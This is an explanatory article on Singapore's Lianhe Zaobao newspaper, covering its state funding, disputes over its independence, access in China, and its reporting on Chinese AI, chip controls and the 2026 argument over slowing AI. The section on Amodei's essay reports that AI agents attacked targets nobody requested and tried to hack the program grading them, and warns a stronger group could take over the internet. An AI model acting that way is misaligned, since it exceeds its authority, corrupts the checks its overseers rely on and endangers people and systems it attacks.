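# Lianhe Zaobao's coverage of China's AI industry and US–China AI rivalry

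## The newspaper, its readers in China and the dispute over its independence

Lianhe Zaobao (联合早报, "United Morning Post"), or Zaobao, is Singapore's main Chinese-language daily newspaper. Its publisher, SPH Media, is a non-profit company that receives large state grants. Zaobao's coverage of China's artificial intelligence (AI) industry also reaches readers in the country itself, because the paper has millions of readers in mainland China, where few foreign news outlets are freely available. Zaobao has had much to report since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek startled the industry with a cheap and capable model. How far to rely on this coverage depends partly on whether the paper softens its reporting to stay accessible in China, which has long been disputed.

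Lianhe Zaobao dates from March 1983, when the Singapore editions of Nanyang Siang Pau and Sin Chew Jit Poh merged. The businessman Tan Kah Kee had founded the first in 1923, and Aw Boon Haw had founded the second in 1929. A year after the merger, Zaobao became part of Singapore Press Holdings, a group that brought together the country's English, Chinese and Malay papers. S. Iswaran (2021), then communications minister, said in *Ministerial Statement by Minister S Iswaran at the Parliament Sitting* that the government wanted this second merger to keep the non-English press alive as Singaporeans shifted to English. He quoted Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, who had worried about "how to preserve at least one quality Chinese newspaper".

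In December 2021 Singapore Press Holdings, a listed company, handed its newspapers to SPH Media Trust, a company limited by guarantee, which has members instead of profit-seeking shareholders. The members include the banks DBS, UOB and OCBC and four universities, according to a minister's reply in the Leader of the Opposition's *Funding for SPH Media Trust* (2024). Its first chairman, Khaw Boon Wan, was a former cabinet minister. In September 2026 Khaw announced that the chief executive, Chan Yeng Kit, would succeed him. A 1974 press law gives the state further influence. It requires newspaper companies to issue management shares, each carrying 200 votes on hiring and firing, and nobody may transfer these shares without the ministry's approval.

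In 2022 the government committed up to S$900 million to the trust over five years, or up to S$180 million a year, subject to performance targets (The Online Citizen, *Josephine Teo touts state-funded media as bulwark against misinformation*, 2026). Actual payments have been higher. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information told parliament in a written answer that it had paid S$260.6 million in the 2024 financial year, "in line with the current funding agreement", and that another S$28.9 million was available if the company met its targets (MDDI, 2025). The company missed some of them. SPH Media's titles together reached 70% of residents in 2024, but reach dipped among young people and readers of the non-English titles, and Mothership (2025), a Singapore news site, reported that the ministry would reduce the bonus accordingly. These sums cover the whole company, including the much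 larger Straits Times.

### Who reads it

Recent circulation figures are scarce because SPH Media does not publish the numbers that its listed predecessor did. Zaobao sold 187,900 copies a day in the mid-2010s, print and digital together, then 144,000 in 2020 and 136,900 in 2021. Even the 2021 figure may be too high, since it emerged in January 2023 that SPH Media's titles had overstated their daily circulation by 10 to 12%. The best substitute is survey data from the Reuters Institute. In its *Singapore* page for 2025, 8% of respondents said they used Zaobao for news, against 46% for Mothership. The institute's 2021 survey put Zaobao's weekly reach at 8% offline and 7% online, so its audience in Singapore looks small and fairly steady.

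The audience in China is many times larger. In 1993 Zaobao became the first foreign Chinese-language newspaper with permission for public distribution in China, and in 1995 the first Chinese newspaper to go online, according to Lingua Sinica, a publication on Chinese-language media. Since 2019 it has also run ThinkChina, an English-language magazine of reporting and comment on China. The most recent figure for mainland readership is the Washington Post's from 2023, "over 4 million" a month. In 2019 the Jamestown Foundation in Washington estimated the website's readership at five million. Both figures are old, and neither is audited.

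Zaobao gives these readers its own reporting as well as wire copy. It has correspondents in Beijing, Shanghai, Chongqing and the Guangzhou–Shenzhen area, and also in Hong Kong, Taipei, Tokyo, Seoul and Kuala Lumpur. This is an advantage in covering Chinese AI companies, because a reporter in Shenzhen can visit a chip trader or call an engineer and speak to them in Chinese.

### The Washington Post's report and the replies

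On 24 July 2023 the Washington Post published a long article by Shibani Mahtani, "In Singapore, loud echoes of Beijing's positions generate anxiety". Mahtani argued that Zaobao had shifted towards Beijing, and that the Chinese market was a large part of the reason. Zaobao published a rebuttal the next day. It had answered the Post's questions in writing before the article appeared, and Mothership (2023) printed a summary of the claims beside Zaobao's replies. Another Mothership article, Winnie Li's *Washington Post article made biased comments & unfair statements* (2023), contains the full questions and answers.

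Ten current and former Zaobao reporters, all anonymous, told the Post that the paper's leaders put keeping access to China ahead of critical coverage. This was the central charge against the paper. Zaobao earns money from mainland readers through advertising and paid advertorials. In 2019, at the height of the Hong Kong protests, its main page on the Chinese messaging service WeChat went offline, which the paper took as a warning, according to the Post. Zaobao denied that the risk of a block decides what it reports. It said mainland users sometimes cannot open some or all of its reports, "but we maintain our usual stance". It also objected to the premise that an outlet which is not anti-China must be pro-China. Both the anonymous accusation and the denial are hard to test from outside, so the published articles are better evidence.

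The Post and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank partly funded by the Australian government, analysed more than 700 Zaobao articles from 2022 and early 2023 on subjects such as Taiwan, Xinjiang and the protests in China and Hong Kong. They found that Zaobao cited or republished pro-Communist Party and state sources more than any others. Zaobao's first articles on the "blank paper" protests of 2022, set off by a deadly fire in Urumqi, all relied on Chinese state sources, and at least nine stories carried accusations of foreign interference without a contrasting view. Reporters told the Post that, under an informal rule, the paper gave balanced coverage of matters core to Singapore and Beijing's account of the rest.

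Zaobao answered that its primary source wherever it reports is official local information, that it also quotes Western media and news agencies heavily, and that its principle is to report what China and other countries say side by side. It did not dispute the nine stories. The Post's totals also have a weakness, because they depend on who counts as "pro-CCP". The outlets that Zaobao republished most on these subjects were China Times and United Daily News, two Taiwanese papers that the Post classed as pro-CCP. Both favour closer ties with the mainland, but they are private newspapers in a democracy, and classifying them differently would change the totals. Technology was not among the subjects the Post named.

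Its most concrete finding was that since 2016 Zaobao had run regular opinion columns by at least two party officials, whom it introduced only as China affairs commentators. One, Ding Songquan, sat on the party committee of Huzhou College in Zhejiang province. The other, Deng Qingbo, headed the online propaganda and comment division of Hunan province's cyberspace administration. Deng's post is especially relevant to AI coverage because the national Cyberspace Administration of China is also the country's main regulator of chatbots and other generative AI. A third columnist, Xing Yuchao, sometimes published near-identical pieces in Zaobao and in China Daily, a party-owned newspaper.

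Zaobao did not deny any of the affiliations. It replied that only its editorials state its position, and that its opinion pages carry American and Japanese contributors as well as Chinese ones, including mainland writers who use pseudonyms because they disagree with their government. It said it checks writers' backgrounds as far as possible "while respecting how they wish to describe themselves". Zaobao concedes most of the point by saying this, because a columnist whose job is online propaganda has an obvious reason to prefer the title of commentator.

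The Post also reported that Sun Haiyan, then China's ambassador, had told an editor at SPH Media that the company should help tell positive stories about China. Zaobao said that it engages with many ambassadors and had printed an article by Sun as a right of reply to its editor-in-chief's column. The Post also raised Zaobao's partnership with SenseTime, a Chinese AI company under US sanctions over its alleged part in abuses against Uyghurs. Zaobao described the partnership as a one-year, non-binding arrangement to explore AI tools for visual content. Readers would still want to know that the newspaper had a partner in the Chinese AI industry, which it covers.

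Singapore's government defended the paper. Lui Tuck Yew, Singapore's ambassador in Washington, wrote to the Post that the article "wrongly suggests" that Zaobao echoes Beijing's propaganda. In *Letter to the Editor*, Lui (2023) cited readers' praise for the paper and a poll in which 86% of Singaporeans wanted their government not to take sides between the United States and China. The Post printed an edited version without the word "wrongly", which annoyed the embassy. The poll measured opinion on foreign policy, however, and Lui did not address the unlabelled columnists or the Urumqi stories.

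Two months later, the prime minister discussed the matter in more detail in *PM Lee Hsien Loong at Lianhe Zaobao's Centennial Gala Dinner* (Lee, 2023). He called the paper independent and objective, and noted that some people accuse it of leaning to China and others of leaning to the United States. But he also said that when Zaobao publishes foreign contributors, it should make sure that readers are "aware who these writers are speaking for". On this issue, he was closer to the Post than to the paper's own reply. Lee treated independence as resisting foreign influence so that Zaobao can go on speaking for Singapore and safeguarding its interests, and did not mention independence from the Singapore government. He said separately that the state funds SPH Media because it sees the importance of high-quality, authoritative and influential mainstream media.

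Officials have continued to praise the paper. At a March 2025 event in Beijing marking its 30 years online, Singapore's deputy prime minister, Heng Swee Keat, said that many Chinese political and business leaders read Zaobao every day because they find it accurate and neutral (Heng, 2025, *DPM Heng Swee Keat at the Lianhe Zaobao Online 30th Anniversary Launch*). That is unlikely to reassure the paper's critics. A few months later State Media Monitor, a project that tracks government-linked outlets, reported that SPH Media was expanding its work with Chinese state media such as the Xinhua news agency.

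### What an academic study found

Daniel Hammond, a lecturer in Chinese politics at the University of Edinburgh who is not a party to the dispute, studied Zaobao's coverage in *The Favourable Partner* (2019). He used the search engine on Zaobao's website to collect two sets of articles from September 2008 to October 2015, 98 that matched "China and Southeast Asia" and 185 that matched "China and Singapore". He then used software to find the words that appeared unusually often in each set compared with a standard sample of Chinese press writing. Hammond chose two terms, "South China Sea" and "develop" (发展), and read 20 random extracts of 100 characters for each term in each set.

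"South China Sea", where China has territorial disputes with several neighbours, appeared 166 times in the regional articles and 28 times in the Singapore ones, or about ten times as often per word. "Develop" was more common in the Singapore set, with 664 uses against 226 in the regional one. In the extracts, articles on China and Singapore likewise focused on trade, investment and friendship between leaders, while those on the wider region included the idea of China as a threat and criticism of both its conduct and the United States. Hammond concluded that the paper acts as China's "critical friend", and uses Southeast Asia to voice complaints that it leaves out of articles on the bilateral relationship.

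That does not fit well with either the view that Zaobao is simply a Beijing mouthpiece or the paper's account of itself as neutral throughout. But the study is modest, and its articles predate the shift that the Post described. It does not separate news from opinion in its short extracts, and Hammond notes that several of the more critical ones came from columns by an academic. The tone tended to depend on who was quoted, with articles that quoted China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, reading as more favourable to China. Hammond also gathered a year of Zaobao's articles on US–China relations, which would have been the closest match to the AI rivalry, but left them out of the published analysis.

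### Blocks in China and two websites

The paper has lost its mainland readers more than once. In December 2009 its website stopped loading in China. An employee in its China advertising department told Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster with US government funding, that nobody knew why, and a colleague in Singapore cited technical problems on the Chinese side. Analysts in China suspected a recent article headlined "Cyber Crackdown in China Angers Netizens", according to Radio Free Asia's *China Blocks Singapore Site*. The site became inaccessible in China again in 2017, with no official reason given, and the WeChat block followed in 2019. If the analysts were right about 2009, the paper had printed something the censors would not tolerate, but this history also gives its managers a reason to be careful now.

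In June 2023, readers in Hong Kong found that they could open most of Zaobao's site but not an article on President Joe Biden calling Xi Jinping a dictator, or articles on the anniversary of the 1989 Tiananmen massacre. Radio Free Asia's *Singapore newspaper article on Biden's 'dictator' comment blocked in Hong Kong* quoted experts who disagreed about the cause. Zhou Shuguang, a network engineer, thought the block had probably happened on servers in Hong Kong, under local law, but did not rule out self-censorship. Wong Ho-wa, a data scientist, thought the paper itself had blocked the pages, because an outside block would normally take down a whole site. Zaobao told the broadcaster it was looking into the matter.

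The Post also claimed that Zaobao had built a separate version of its website for China to avoid a block, which would fit Wong's explanation. Zaobao runs two addresses, zaobao.com for readers in greater China and zaobao.com.sg for Singapore and elsewhere. The Post's questions did not mention a separate site, and neither the answers nor the rebuttal dealt with it. The reason for the two sites and the differences between them remain in dispute.

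A number of Zaobao's AI articles may run on both its Singapore site and its China-facing one. Their metadata, the labels in a web page's code that readers do not see, contains both "zbsg" and "zbcom", which look like tags for the two sites. This inference rests only on the tags' names, and it does not establish that the two versions have identical text or that people on the mainland can open them.

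Access on the mainland also seems to vary by location. On 26 November 2025, the Chinese service 17CE (2025), which loads a web page from many locations at once, tested a page whose response named Zaobao's domains. The page loaded in Tianjin but failed in Shenzhen and Changzhou, where the lookup of the site's address failed. Either a block or an ordinary network fault can cause this.

### Telling the kinds of article apart

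It helps readers to know what kind of piece they are reading, because only the editorials give the paper's own view and much of the dispute is about sources.

| Kind | How to recognise it | Whose account it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Relayed report | Credits a news agency, another outlet, a research firm or Chinese state media for most of its content | The original source's |
| Own reporting | Names a Zaobao journalist and quotes people who spoke to the paper (受访, "interviewed") | The journalist's and the interviewees' |
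| China feature (中国特稿) | A long staff article on one Chinese subject | The journalist's and the interviewees' |
| Afternoon column (下午察) | A staff column on a current subject in Chinese news | The staff writer's, often with material from other media |
| Outside commentary | A signed opinion piece by someone not on the staff | The contributor's alone |
| Editorial (社论) | An unsigned leading article | The newspaper's |

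These categories sometimes overlap. A staff article may open with two agency reports and add one interview of Zaobao's own. When the paper relays reports from mainland outlets under party-state control, it often labels the outlets 中国官媒 ("Chinese official media"), which gives readers some of the context that the Post found missing in 2022. In outside commentary, the description of the writer is worth checking, as Ding's and Deng's columns showed.

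Non-subscribers can read only the opening paragraphs of many articles. A critic's comment or a Chinese official's reply may appear further down, so its absence from the free part is not evidence of slant.

The story these articles follow began well before DeepSeek. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. These export controls, which are government limits on supplying listed technology to foreign users, target computing power (算力), the chips and data centres that companies need to train and run AI models. Washington has revised the controls repeatedly, most recently with the chip rules of November 2026. Many Chinese companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so that outside developers can adopt and improve them. Some American companies accuse Chinese rivals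 of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Distillation can make scarce chips go further by transferring some of the stronger model's ability at a fraction of the original cost, and chip controls alone do not prevent it.

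## DeepSeek, Chinese AI companies and Chinese rules, January 2025 to August 2026

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration, and American technology shares plunged a week later. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in several steps before it answers. It was free to download and performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, the first well-known model of this type. On 21 February Zaobao's lifestyle pages ran a feature about R1, Huang Shaowei's *DeepSeek From China to the World* (2025). A blog has an English machine translation, but it is not reliable for the exact wording.

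The feature is the paper's own reporting. Huang, a senior reporter on its supplement, interviewed Vladislav Tushkanov of the Russian cybersecurity company Kaspersky and two academics in Singapore, Li Boyang of Nanyang Technological University and Anthony Tung of the National University of Singapore. Tung had long worried that small and medium-sized companies could not afford AI. He thought DeepSeek would let Singapore make scientific and economic progress despite having fewer resources than the American technology companies. This perspective was the main contribution of reporting from Singapore, since most coverage elsewhere treated R1 as part of a contest between two great powers.

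Tung also explained that the model was cheap to run because DeepSeek built it as a "mixture of experts", with 256 small specialist networks, only eight of which are used for any given piece of text. This saves a great deal of calculation, but all 256 experts still have to be held in memory, so the full R1 needs a powerful server. The versions that run on a laptop or phone are much smaller, weaker models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. Li cautioned that R1 still made mistakes when multiplying large numbers, as OpenAI's reasoning models did.

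The emphasis on access has held up well. Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute, later gave a similar explanation, that R1 and its predecessor V3 were appealing because they were free to use and adapt, fairly cheap to run, and good enough for many purposes, though not the best at everything. Huang also reported that companies had adopted R1 quickly. Microsoft and Amazon were offering it on their cloud services within weeks, Tencent was testing it in WeChat, and more than 200 Chinese companies had announced that they were using it.

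### Censorship and China's rules for chatbots

Huang reported that DeepSeek either refused to answer questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, Tibet, Xinjiang and "June Fourth" (the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown) or gave answers in line with the Chinese government's position. Lianhe Zaobao could easily have left this out of a lifestyle feature if its main concern had been to avoid trouble with mainland censors.

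The treatment was brief, though, and only Tushkanov commented. He said that every company must comply with the laws of its country, and that this was neither a technical issue nor a matter of safety. The main rules are China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023. They require public chatbots and similar services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that endangers national unity or incites subversion. Since September 2025, a separate rule has required services to label AI-made content with a visible notice and another in the file's metadata.

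Huang quoted nobody who objected to the content restrictions, and Tushkanov's answer was incomplete. Some of the refusals come from the model's training, so they can persist when someone downloads R1 and runs it outside China. That made them a practical concern, as well as a political one, for Singapore businesses considering building on R1. Three days before the feature appeared, the American company Perplexity had released a retrained version of R1 intended to remove the refusals.

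Tushkanov was more helpful on privacy, the concern that had led South Korea to suspend downloads of DeepSeek's app. He distinguished the chatbot, which sends users' data to the company, from the downloadable model, which people can run entirely on their own machines. He also said researchers had found a security hole in one of DeepSeek's databases, which the company quickly fixed.

### What R1 proved about chip controls

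Huang argued that the American chip controls had forced DeepSeek to become more inventive. Li cited the company's claim that it had trained the model for US$6 million on 2,000 Nvidia H800 chips, and compared this with estimates of US$80 million to US$100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. The comparison overstates DeepSeek's cost advantage, because its figure covers only the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1, and leaves out earlier research and experiments.

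The argument itself has a sound technical basis. Nvidia designed the H800 for the Chinese market after the first controls, slowing the connections between chips to meet the limits. DeepSeek's engineers therefore had to reduce the data passing between chips, partly by writing instructions in a lower-level language than programmers normally use. Li compared this to changing an air conditioner's temperature by half a degree when the remote control only works in whole degrees, so somebody has to open the machine and adjust the parts directly.

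But R1 was a poor test of whether the controls could hold China back, because DeepSeek had trained it on H800 chips, which Nvidia was free to sell to China until Washington banned the sales in late 2023. The feature, published in Singapore and about how DeepSeek coped with scarce chips, should also have mentioned that US officials were already looking into whether the company had obtained restricted chips through intermediaries in Singapore. On 27 February, six days after publication, Singapore prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers suspected of containing restricted Nvidia chips. Prosecutors accused the men of making false statements to suppliers and did not accuse DeepSeek of anything.

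Later events partly supported Huang. In March 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said the United States could not realistically expect a lead of more than a year or two, as Lim (2025) reported in *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have 'narrowed' AI gap with U.S.* That November, Chatham House's *Low-cost Chinese AI models forge ahead, even in the US* (2025) described a case similar to R1, in which the Beijing company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2 Thinking model on H800s stockpiled before the ban. The model beat leading OpenAI and Anthropic models on several standard tests, which Chatham House credited to improvements in design and training. An analyst told the German broadcaster DW that the chip curbs had made Chinese labs "more creative and efficient", which is almost exactly what Huang had written.

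However, efficiency has not made up for the shortage. Chatham House also noted that the United States had far more data-centre capacity. In January 2026, eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* reported caution within the Chinese industry. DeepSeek's usage limits of November 2026 are another sign that computing power remains a constraint. The feature explained well how a company can do more with a given number of chips, but covered less of what that company might have done with more chips.

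Zaobao has also published a gloomier view, in an outside commentary by Zhang Fan titled *中国人工智能的隐形天花板* ("The invisible ceiling of Chinese AI", 5 June 2026). Zhang began with Trump's visit to Beijing that May. At least four of the 17 business leaders who travelled with Trump came from the chip industry, including the heads of Nvidia, Qualcomm and Micron. Zhang took this as a better guide to what worried both governments than any diplomatic communiqué.

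### DeepSeek's own chip

A month later, on 7 July, Lianhe Zaobao's *深度求索据报正在开发自有AI晶片 或加剧华为挑战* (2026) relayed a Reuters exclusive from the same day on how DeepSeek hoped to reduce its dependence on other companies' chips. Three unnamed people told Reuters that DeepSeek was developing its own chip. The project was at an early stage, though one of them said it had begun about a year before. DeepSeek was talking to chip designers, manufacturers and memory companies, and was hiring engineers without advertising the jobs.

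The chip is for inference, the stage at which a finished model answers users. If it works, it could make DeepSeek's services cheaper and easier to supply, but the company would still need other chips to train its next model. DeepSeek has turned increasingly to Huawei. It adapted its V4 model, released in April 2026, to Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei said its processors had done part of the training of V4-Flash, a lighter version.

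Zaobao converted one figure into Singapore dollars but added no interviews, and the article contains no comment from DeepSeek, Huawei or an independent engineer. Zaobao attributes the claims carefully, and the headline includes 据报 ("reportedly"). It does not present the news as a story of Chinese self-reliance. It repeats Reuters' judgement that Huawei's products remain well behind Nvidia's best, and that Huawei has roughly half of a US$50 billion Chinese market partly because of the American ban. It also notes that in 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, called the export controls a challenge for the company, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had mainly helped it.

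### Two camps, or one market?

Lianhe Zaobao journalist Liu Sha wrote two articles that summer on how far the rivalry would divide the world's AI users. The first, *学者：全球AI不会变成中美两个阵营* (2026), appeared on 4 June and reported one scholar's view that China and the United States dominate AI but that the rest of the world will not split into two camps behind them. The prediction suits Singapore, which does not want to choose between the two powers, and would also suit Chinese companies looking for customers abroad.

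Liu's second article was a China feature, Lianhe Zaobao's *中国缩小与美国前沿差距引恐慌* (2026), published on 16 August. The full headline describes panic as China narrows its gap with the US frontier, countermeasures by Washington and rare price cuts in Silicon Valley. The Chinese original is paywalled after its opening, but The Business Times, an English-language paper also owned by SPH Media, ran a version under Liu's byline on 30 August, *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026).

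This article is Lianhe Zaobao's own reporting and opens with two users. Li Jianian, a Chinese entrepreneur in Los Angeles, had installed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on a local server. He used it for some of the work he had previously given to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found it as good for about 70% of his daily tasks. A video creator in Chengdu, identified by the pseudonym Cheng Xiao, still thought Claude was "smarter" at complex programming, but Anthropic does not offer its services in China. He used a virtual private network to reach Claude and paid a middleman to top up his account. When Anthropic blocked the account, he switched to OpenAI's Codex.

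The two people are well chosen, because each prefers a product from the other side for at least part of his work. They give the scholar's prediction some support, though two people cannot establish a trend. Cheng's case also shows the prediction's limits, since he could use an American model only by getting round the rules, and governments may restrict such choices further. The Business Times version links to a report that the United States was telling partners to pick a side in the AI race.

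Liu's figures on the market were similarly mixed:

| Measure | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million output tokens | US$4.40 (GLM-5.2) | US$10 (Claude Sonnet 5) |
| Places among the ten most-used models on OpenRouter | 8 | 2 |
| Largest share of spending, out of nearly 30 kinds of task | 7 kinds | Most of the rest |

Companies measure and charge for a model's use in tokens, which are small pieces of text. OpenRouter gives developers access to many companies' models. Its rankings probably overstate the Chinese share of the world market because they leave out everyone who buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Liu helpfully includes spending figures too. Customers were sending Chinese models a great deal of text, but they still spent more on American ones for most kinds of work.

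The English headline's claim that China is "forcing" the price cuts slightly overstates the evidence. OpenAI did cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and that of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%, and Anthropic dropped a planned price increase for Sonnet 5. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026), published two days before the Chinese feature, also linked the price war to Chinese competition. But it also cited companies' AI bills, which had risen so much that companies were rationing use and looking for cheaper models of any kind.

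### How large the gap was

Liu wrote that Anthropic's Fable 5 still led several rankings, while GLM-5.2, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max were approaching Claude on multiple tasks. The Intelligence Index, from the independent research firm Artificial Analysis, combines nine tests of economically useful work. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the scores from around GLM-5.2's release. GLM-5.2 scored 51, compared with 56 for Claude Opus 4.8, 55 for GPT-5.5 and 44 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

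Zhipu's best model therefore scored about 9% below the higher of those two American scores, which fits Liu's description. The comparison includes neither Fable 5 nor Kimi K3, so it is not quite the one that readers in August needed. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, said that his company could match Fable before the first quarter of the next year, according to The Standard's *A new inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up*. His forecast was confident, but it implied that Zhipu was still behind.

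Kimi K3, released in mid-July, came closer. In tests by the evaluator Arena, it beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of websites and apps that users see). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported this result and declared America's commanding lead "gone". Analysts in Shen's South China Morning Post article *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) were less sweeping and thought the model could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) said on 30 July that the gap was much smaller than people had thought.

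Zaobao's feature looks restrained compared with these, and would have given readers a more cautious picture than Axios did. "Panic" is a strong word for a headline, but American and Hong Kong outlets had been describing the same alarm for a month, and Liu wrote in the introduction that the leading American models were more capable.

The gap continued to narrow after August. *美国AI企业对中国同业领先优势大幅收窄 降至新低* (Lianhe Zaobao, 2026), published on 5 October, relayed research from Bloomberg that put the American lead at its lowest ever and called this a threat to US technological dominance. Four days later, the state-run China Daily put the lead at around 3%, also a record low, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (孙, 2026). A 3% difference in performance can still matter a good deal to customers if it is in the hardest tasks, such as the complex programming for which Cheng kept going back to Claude.

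## The argument over slowing AI down, September and October 2026

The shrinking American lead was also central to that autumn's argument over AI safety. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called on AI companies to slow development of their most advanced models. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing far faster since about the summer, largely because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A group of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that in six to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet.

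Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order. Each leading company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic immediately committed to this. AI companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, with ways to verify compliance. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

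The plan also limited any slowdown by democratic countries to the length of the American lead over China, because Chinese developers would otherwise overtake them. A six-month lead would allow a delay of up to six months. Amodei therefore wanted to widen the lead too. He asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, and to act against chip smuggling and the remote use of data centres abroad. He also wanted action against distillation and the theft of models' trained parameters. If the lead was at a record low by October, as the research Lianhe Zaobao relayed suggested, Amodei's condition left little room to slow down.

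Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind broadly supported him, but President Trump did not. According to Guancha, a nationalist news site in Shanghai, Trump said on 13 September that the United States was ahead of China in AI and that whoever won in AI would win overall. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that OpenAI and Anthropic were free to slow down by themselves if they thought their models were dangerous.

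Voluntary promises followed, but there was no general slowdown. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an agreement on internal risk monitoring, outside review and oversight by company boards. The agreement has no legal force, as the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV noted, citing the Guardian. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and described steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily.

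### The report of 15 September

Zaobao first covered the proposal on 13 September. Two days later its journalist Liu Liu turned to the Chinese response, in Lianhe Zaobao's *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义 学者指中美AI合作需剥离战略竞争* (2026). The headline describes China answering the "slowdown theory" with a call for multilateralism, while scholars say that cooperation on AI must be separated from strategic rivalry. The article combines relayed statements with interviews, and it keeps the speakers apart:

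| Speaker | What Zaobao attributed to them |
|---|---|
| China's foreign ministry, 14 September | AI affects the well-being of all humanity, and spreading threat narratives is in nobody's interest |
| China's foreign ministry, 15 September | AI needs true multilateralism, because a few countries or companies can hardly produce a workable solution |
| Global Times, 13 September | Amodei's essay hides many clauses meant to contain China, and politicises a technical problem |
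| Global Times, 15 September | Amodei invokes the public interest and national security, but wants to protect a technological monopoly |
| Amodei | Slowing down depends on widening the lead over China. A Chinese victory would gravely endanger the world, but the two countries should discuss AI safety |
| Zhu Feida, Singapore Management University | Americans agree on staying ahead of China but disagree about how, and about how great the risks are. China does care about safety, but objects to being treated as a threat |
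| The interviewed scholars together, including Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing | AI agents may become a new front in the rivalry. The difficulty is separating shared risks from strategic competition |

Zaobao's summary of the Global Times editorial is fair. The editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its real aim was "to curb China's AI development", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Zaobao used the same phrase, attributed it to the newspaper and labelled the newspaper as official media, but Stan's headline attributed the phrase "Cold War script" to Beijing. The phrase was popular with state media. Beijing Daily, a party newspaper, posted an article on 13 September whose headline accused America's "tech right" of serving up a Cold War script aimed at Chinese AI.

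Zaobao was also up to date on the government's position. Liu quoted two replies to Amodei, while Guancha's report of 14 September relied on remarks that the foreign ministry's Mao Ning had made on 11 September, the day before Amodei published.

Zaobao's summary of Amodei's essay is less exact. It called widening the lead the precondition (前提) for slowing down, but the essay treats the existing lead as a limit on how far to slow. Guancha, citing Reuters, had reported this correctly a day earlier. Zaobao did accurately report the restrictions Amodei proposed, his expectation that they could widen the lead considerably in three to five years, and his claim of a grave danger to the world. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) criticises the claim of danger as more asserted than demonstrated, since Amodei does not explain how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination.

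The difference matters because if the lead had to grow first, nothing would happen for years, whereas Anthropic was admitting evaluators immediately. Zaobao's wording makes the offer look emptier than it was, and closer to the Global Times' description of it. The mistake was easy to make, since Amodei asked for a wider lead in the same essay, and a commentary on the mainland portal Ifeng read him the same way. Zaobao also reported his call for talks with China, which it would probably have left out if it were trying to make him look bad.

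Zhu's comment was the most useful to readers for judging the Chinese reaction. On 16 September the Global Times published Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, in which Chinese experts said both American camps were trying to contain China. Zhu agreed that both camps want to stay ahead, but thought they really do disagree about the risks. He also said that China takes safety seriously but rejects the language of threats. This is close to the Chinese foreign ministry's position, though Zhu works in Singapore.

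Some Chinese critics had a more substantial objection than the one about Amodei's motives. Li Yuhua, in an essay on the business site Huxiu, compared the proposal to the banquet at Hongmen, a famous trap in Chinese history, because China would have to join a common slowdown or be accused of shirking its responsibility for AI safety. If that slowdown depended on model tests, monitoring of computing power and outside verification, American industry standards might become the international rules. China could reasonably worry about this even if Amodei were sincere.

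### Brakes on a car: the report of 21 September

Six days later, Chen Jieming tried to explain in Lianhe Zaobao why the two countries approach the problem differently. Chen wrote that both fear losing control of AI, but some American technology leaders want the whole field to slow down, while China prefers to develop quickly and regulate at the same time.

Li Mingjie (李名杰), a programme manager at the Beijing AI safety consultancy Concordia AI, attributed this partly to different ideas of what AI is. The main story in Silicon Valley is about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, which may give whoever builds it first a decisive advantage but may also be too powerful for anyone to control. Chinese policymakers more often see AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the steam engine, whose main use is to transform industry. In this view, safety measures are like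 a car's brakes, which let the driver accelerate with more confidence.

The comparison explains the policy well, but it holds only if the brakes work. Amodei worries that the methods for controlling AI are falling behind its abilities. If he is right, it would make sense to slow down until those methods catch up. Someone who expects AI to behave like earlier technologies has less reason to slow down.

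Chen also reported that Xu Zhijun, Huawei's rotating chairman, said American companies may have noticed risks that Chinese developers have not yet seen, and that Chinese companies may have to come closer to the American level before they see them too. If he is right, China is calm partly because it is behind, and that calm might not last as it catches up. The remark is more credible from Xu than it would be from an American, since Huawei has no obvious interest in praising its competitors' judgement.

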